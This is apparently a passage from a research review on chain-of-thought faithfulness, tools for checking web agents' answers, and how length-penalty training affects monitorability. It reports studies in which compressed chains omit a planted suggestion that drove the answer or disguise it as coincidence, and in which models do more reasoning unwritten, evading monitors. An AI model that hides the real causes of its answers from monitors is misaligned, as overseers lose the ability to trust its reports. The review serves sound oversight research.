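| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
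| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU-Redux consists largely of questions that a model can answer by recall. On these, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, R1's text and internal state progressed toward the answer together. Larger models in the R1 family tended to favour their final answer earlier. Stopping each chain once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

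"Performative" may be too strong for some of these chains. If a chain works through four options in order, the answer will appear late even if every comparison reflects the model's actual reasoning. The probe may also detect an early leaning that the model then tests. The results are good evidence that the text contributed little to the answers to easy questions, but a model can still give accurate reasons for an answer it recalled immediately.

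### Checks that confirm an answer

The argument for treating a removable step as unfaithful is that a faithful chain contains only the steps that produced the answer. If the answer stays the same without a step, that step did not help produce it, so the chain presents as reasoning something that had no effect. On this view, deleting the step makes the chain more faithful.

The main reply is that a useful check often leaves the answer unchanged. A check is real if the agent would have acted differently on a different result, and deleting the step does not test this. A better test would keep step 4 but change what it returns, for example by substituting a page that says another governor passed the bills. If the agent then counts the governors again, it was checking, but if it answers "Republican" anyway, it was not, or at least not in a way that could have helped.

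Zhai and colleagues allow for this reply by calling their ratio a measure of informational redundancy, which does not imply that generating a step was useless.

Faithfulness also depends on what the step claims, and truncation can give an accurate step and an inaccurate one the same score. For example, "Let me confirm that Lingle passed the bills" accurately describes checking an answer the model already holds, but "I still have no idea which party she belonged to" would be inaccurate if the model had already settled on Republican.

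Some evidence suggests that expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty in the model. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark the points where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These points appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the answer the model favoured. The link held across whole responses, but results were inconsistent on whether the written and internal changes happened at the same point. A response that repeatedly expresses doubt therefore probably came from an uncertain model, but a particular "Wait" may not mark a change in the answer it favoured.

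Another problem with the argument for deletion is that removing redundant steps cannot fix unfaithfulness by omission. If a user's remark decided the answer but the chain never mentions it, every remaining step could pass a deletion test and the chain would still omit the cause.

### Finding the steps a reader needs

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examines which steps a person needs to verify a web agent's answer. Two researchers independently labelled all 1,177 steps in 96 runs, which took about 20 hours. A step counted as evidence if a person needed its content, or the state of the page, to trace or verify the answer. Evidence included facts and also the search terms, filters and sort orders the agent used, because an agent can get these wrong. In one run, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searched in Highland Park instead.

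The researchers excluded failed attempts, blocked pages, retries that brought no new information, and navigation such as scrolling or loading a homepage. They agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.80). Only 297 steps (25%) counted as evidence, about three of the twelve steps in an average run.

Some of the other 75% were necessary for the agent but not for a reader, since an agent usually has to load a page before it can apply a filter. Under the guidelines, the evidence in the Hawaii run would probably be steps 1, 3 and 4, without the duplicate search or the search on Abercrombie.

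#### Extracting the evidence

HANSEL is a tool that shows users the pages behind an answer. GPT-5.4 receives the question, the answer and the agent's full run, and selects the evidence pages and the passages to highlight on them. The tool then reopens each page in the state the agent saw, with the same filters and search terms.

The researchers scored this selection by page and by passage, not by step. GPT-5.4 selected 227 of the 497 pages the agents had visited. About 80% of its selections matched the human labels, and it found 86% of the 211 evidence pages. Two annotators judged 84% of the highlighted passages valid. Some of the others did not appear on the page, because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content.

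#### Faster checking, but not clearly better

Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong, and could correct any answer they thought was wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and a standard chat interface with links to sources. Both interfaces showed the agent's actions step by step.

| | HANSEL | Standard interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, correct submissions | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
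| Perceived effort, out of 7 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct submissions, agent was right | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Correct submissions, agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |

HANSEL made checking faster and easier, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants also submitted more correct answers with HANSEL, 46 out of 56 compared with 42 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy, which could be a problem because participants using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of the 28 cases where the agent had made a mistake. Some mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and did not look closely at whether those actions were correct.

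It is also unclear how much the selection of steps contributed, because participants using HANSEL could work directly on the reopened pages. In half of their correct submissions they never left the tool, compared with 2 of 42 for the standard interface. Showing the same selected steps as plain text would separate the benefit of a shorter record from that of a live page.

### Hiding, deleting and training away

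HANSEL hides steps from the reader but keeps the full log. Developers can also delete steps from the agent's context while it works, or train the model not to write them. All three produce a shorter record but carry different risks.

Hiding steps can make an agent's path look more direct than it was. A reader who saw only steps 1, 3 and 4 of the Hawaii run would think the agent had gone straight to Lingle. The hidden search on her successor might mean the agent was unsure which governor was the 6th. HANSEL's instructions have the same effect because they tell GPT-5.4 to discard abandoned plans. The risk of misleading readers is smaller when they can open the full log, as HANSEL's users could.

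Users of commercial models often cannot see the full reasoning, and those who have only a summary cannot tell which steps it leaves out. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI supplied summaries of its models' reasoning and a token count, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models, including Fable and Mythos, omitted both by default.

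Deleting steps from the context changes what the agent reads next, so it can change the answer. The agent may lose a bridge document it needs for a later search. In the small *CRISP* test, however, agents that continued from the critical steps alone were almost as accurate as those that kept everything. Deletion can also leave gaps for the reader. If steps 1 and 2 disappear, the query in step 3 contains Lingle's name with no indication of where the agent found it. A log that people will use for verification should therefore keep the deleted material and record when the agent lost access to it.

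When a model is trained to write fewer steps, there is no fuller log to check later. This matters less for searches, because software outside the model records every tool call, so a search missing from the log did not happen. Nothing independently records the model's thoughts, so a model that writes fewer of them may be reasoning less, or it may be doing the same reasoning without writing it down.

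#### Where the work can go

When a model's reasoning is shortened, some of the work can move to the text that follows it. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning chains cut off after a fixed number of tokens. The model compensated by writing more after its reasoning, which undermined the token savings. Wei and colleagues saw the same shift when they cut chains short without any training.

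A model can also reason internally without writing the steps down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two properties that could make reasoning harder to monitor: how well a model performs without a written chain, and how far it can control what its chain contains. Performance without a chain improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as pretraining improves. Some changes in architecture also improved performance without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain.

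The researchers call these properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with better performance without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that its pre-release tests of models suggest that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

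If a model can do much of a task without writing out its reasoning, it can stay accurate after efficiency training removes steps from its chain. Stable accuracy then shows that the model did not need to write those steps, but the model may still be doing the work they described.

### How brevity training changes the chain

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They used three methods of shortening the chain:

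- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed length during training and rewards it only if the answer is correct by then.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes any difference from the target, in either direction.
- The group length penalty (GLP) rewards a correct response for being shorter than other responses to the same problem.

They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings for each model and 15 in total.

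#### Predicting what the model will do

To measure faithfulness, the researchers tested whether a chain helps an observer to predict the model's other decisions. For example, an observer sees that the model expects one patient to have diabetes, and has to predict its verdict on a similar patient with a higher genetic risk. Three other language models acted as observers, first without the chain and then with it. If a₀ is their accuracy without the chain and a₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

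(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

An observer who improves from 60% to 72% has gained 12 of the 40 available points, for a score of 30%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings.

| Model and method | Chain shortened by | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

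ThinkPrune shortened the chains of Qwen3-8B by 42% and those of Olmo3-7B by 29% without lowering the score, and GLP did not lower the score on Qwen3-8B either. The 11 significant losses must therefore include at least eight of the nine L1 settings, but only two or three of the six ThinkPrune and GLP settings. The total depends heavily on L1 having been tested at three lengths.

Most of the loss came from the models' behaviour, not from missing text. After training, the models answered the same question less consistently, and no explanation can help an observer predict an answer that varies at random. If the model in the example above gives its usual answer 85% of the time, the best possible score is 62.5%. If it does so 80% of the time, the best possible score is 50%. Across the 15 settings, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at 0.46 with the change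 in length.

Before training, for example, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its chains named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it also predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. The chains for prediabetic patients still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

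If faithfulness means only that a chain reflects what produced the answer, this measure may overstate its loss, because a chain can describe one decision accurately and still be a poor guide to the next. The study also compared the trained models with the same models before training. Further training on mathematics could have made them less consistent on medical and financial decisions even without any pressure to be brief.

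The chains also lost some information. When the change from one case to the next altered the model's decision, the chains were already slightly misleading before training. After training, they reduced the observers' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 settings.

#### Detecting a hidden influence

Monitorability is a narrower concept: how well a monitor can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, in this case that something in the prompt changed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a DeepSeek model as the monitor and showed it only the chain. They scored it on how often it detected a real influence and how often it correctly reported none, with 1 as a perfect score.

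In one test, the prompt revealed the user's opinions, for example through emails or browsing history, before the model gave its view on a policy. The monitor's score never fell by more than 0.08, although some reasoning chains were 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it.

The other test added a sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong option, to each of 150 medical exam questions. The score fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but with L1's 512-token target it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

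The chains hid the suggestion's influence in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that matched the suggested option, the share whose chains ignored the suggestion rose from 6% to 40%, according to the monitor. For Qwen3-4B, the share of cases in which the chain mentioned the suggestion but treated it as agreeing with a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. Both models still gave reasons for the answer, but their chains either left out the suggestion that caused it or made the match look like a coincidence. A reader who judged these chains on the relevance and concision of their arguments might well prefer them to the originals.

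The loss was greater where training had shortened the chain by a larger fraction of its original length (correlation 0.68). The researchers argue that absolute length matters less, because Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune but scored lower (0.49 versus 0.83). But the two models may respond differently to the same suggestion.

*Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (Little, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar test on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. Training with a length penalty sharply reduced reasoning tokens and preserved most of the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Misleading hints influenced the answers about as much as before, but a monitor could attribute fewer answers to them. This agrees with the medical results under the shortest target and only partly conflicts with the study by Lewis-Lim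 and colleagues, in which milder settings lost little.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning chains are typically more monitorable. That trend comes from varying the size of models and how much they reason, so it does not establish what happens when training shortens a particular model's chains.

#### What compression removes

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for 200 steps with a length penalty that depended on answering correctly. A model judge then rated each chain from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether a person could understand it unaided). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

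| Questions | Score before | Score after compression | Loss later recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |

Scores fell by 2% to 8% of their original values, a modest loss given that the average chain on GPQA-Diamond shrank from 71 sentences to 24. But the score reflects a judge's impression of how complete and readable the reasoning is. It doesn't measure whether anyone could detect a hidden influence.

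The researchers also used a form of truncation to measure whether the reasoning affected the answer. They sampled continuations from successive points in each chain and counted a passage as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. If compression had mainly removed inconsequential passages, the share of consequential ones should have risen. It fell from 29.0% to 26.4%, well within the margin of error. The share of chains with at least one consequential passage also changed little, from 41.9% to 37.4%. The penalty therefore appears to have removed consequential and inconsequential passages in roughly equal proportion, rather than selecting the redundant ones.

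The last two columns of the table come from a second round of training, which rewarded the model when an output was more likely given its own chain than given other chains sampled for the same question. This encourages a chain to contain information specific to the output that follows. This training recovered about a quarter to a half of the lost monitorability and lost less than 30% of the token savings. A simple reward for writing more was competitive with it in this experiment, so much of what the compressed chains lacked may have been ordinary explanation that the model could restore by writing more.
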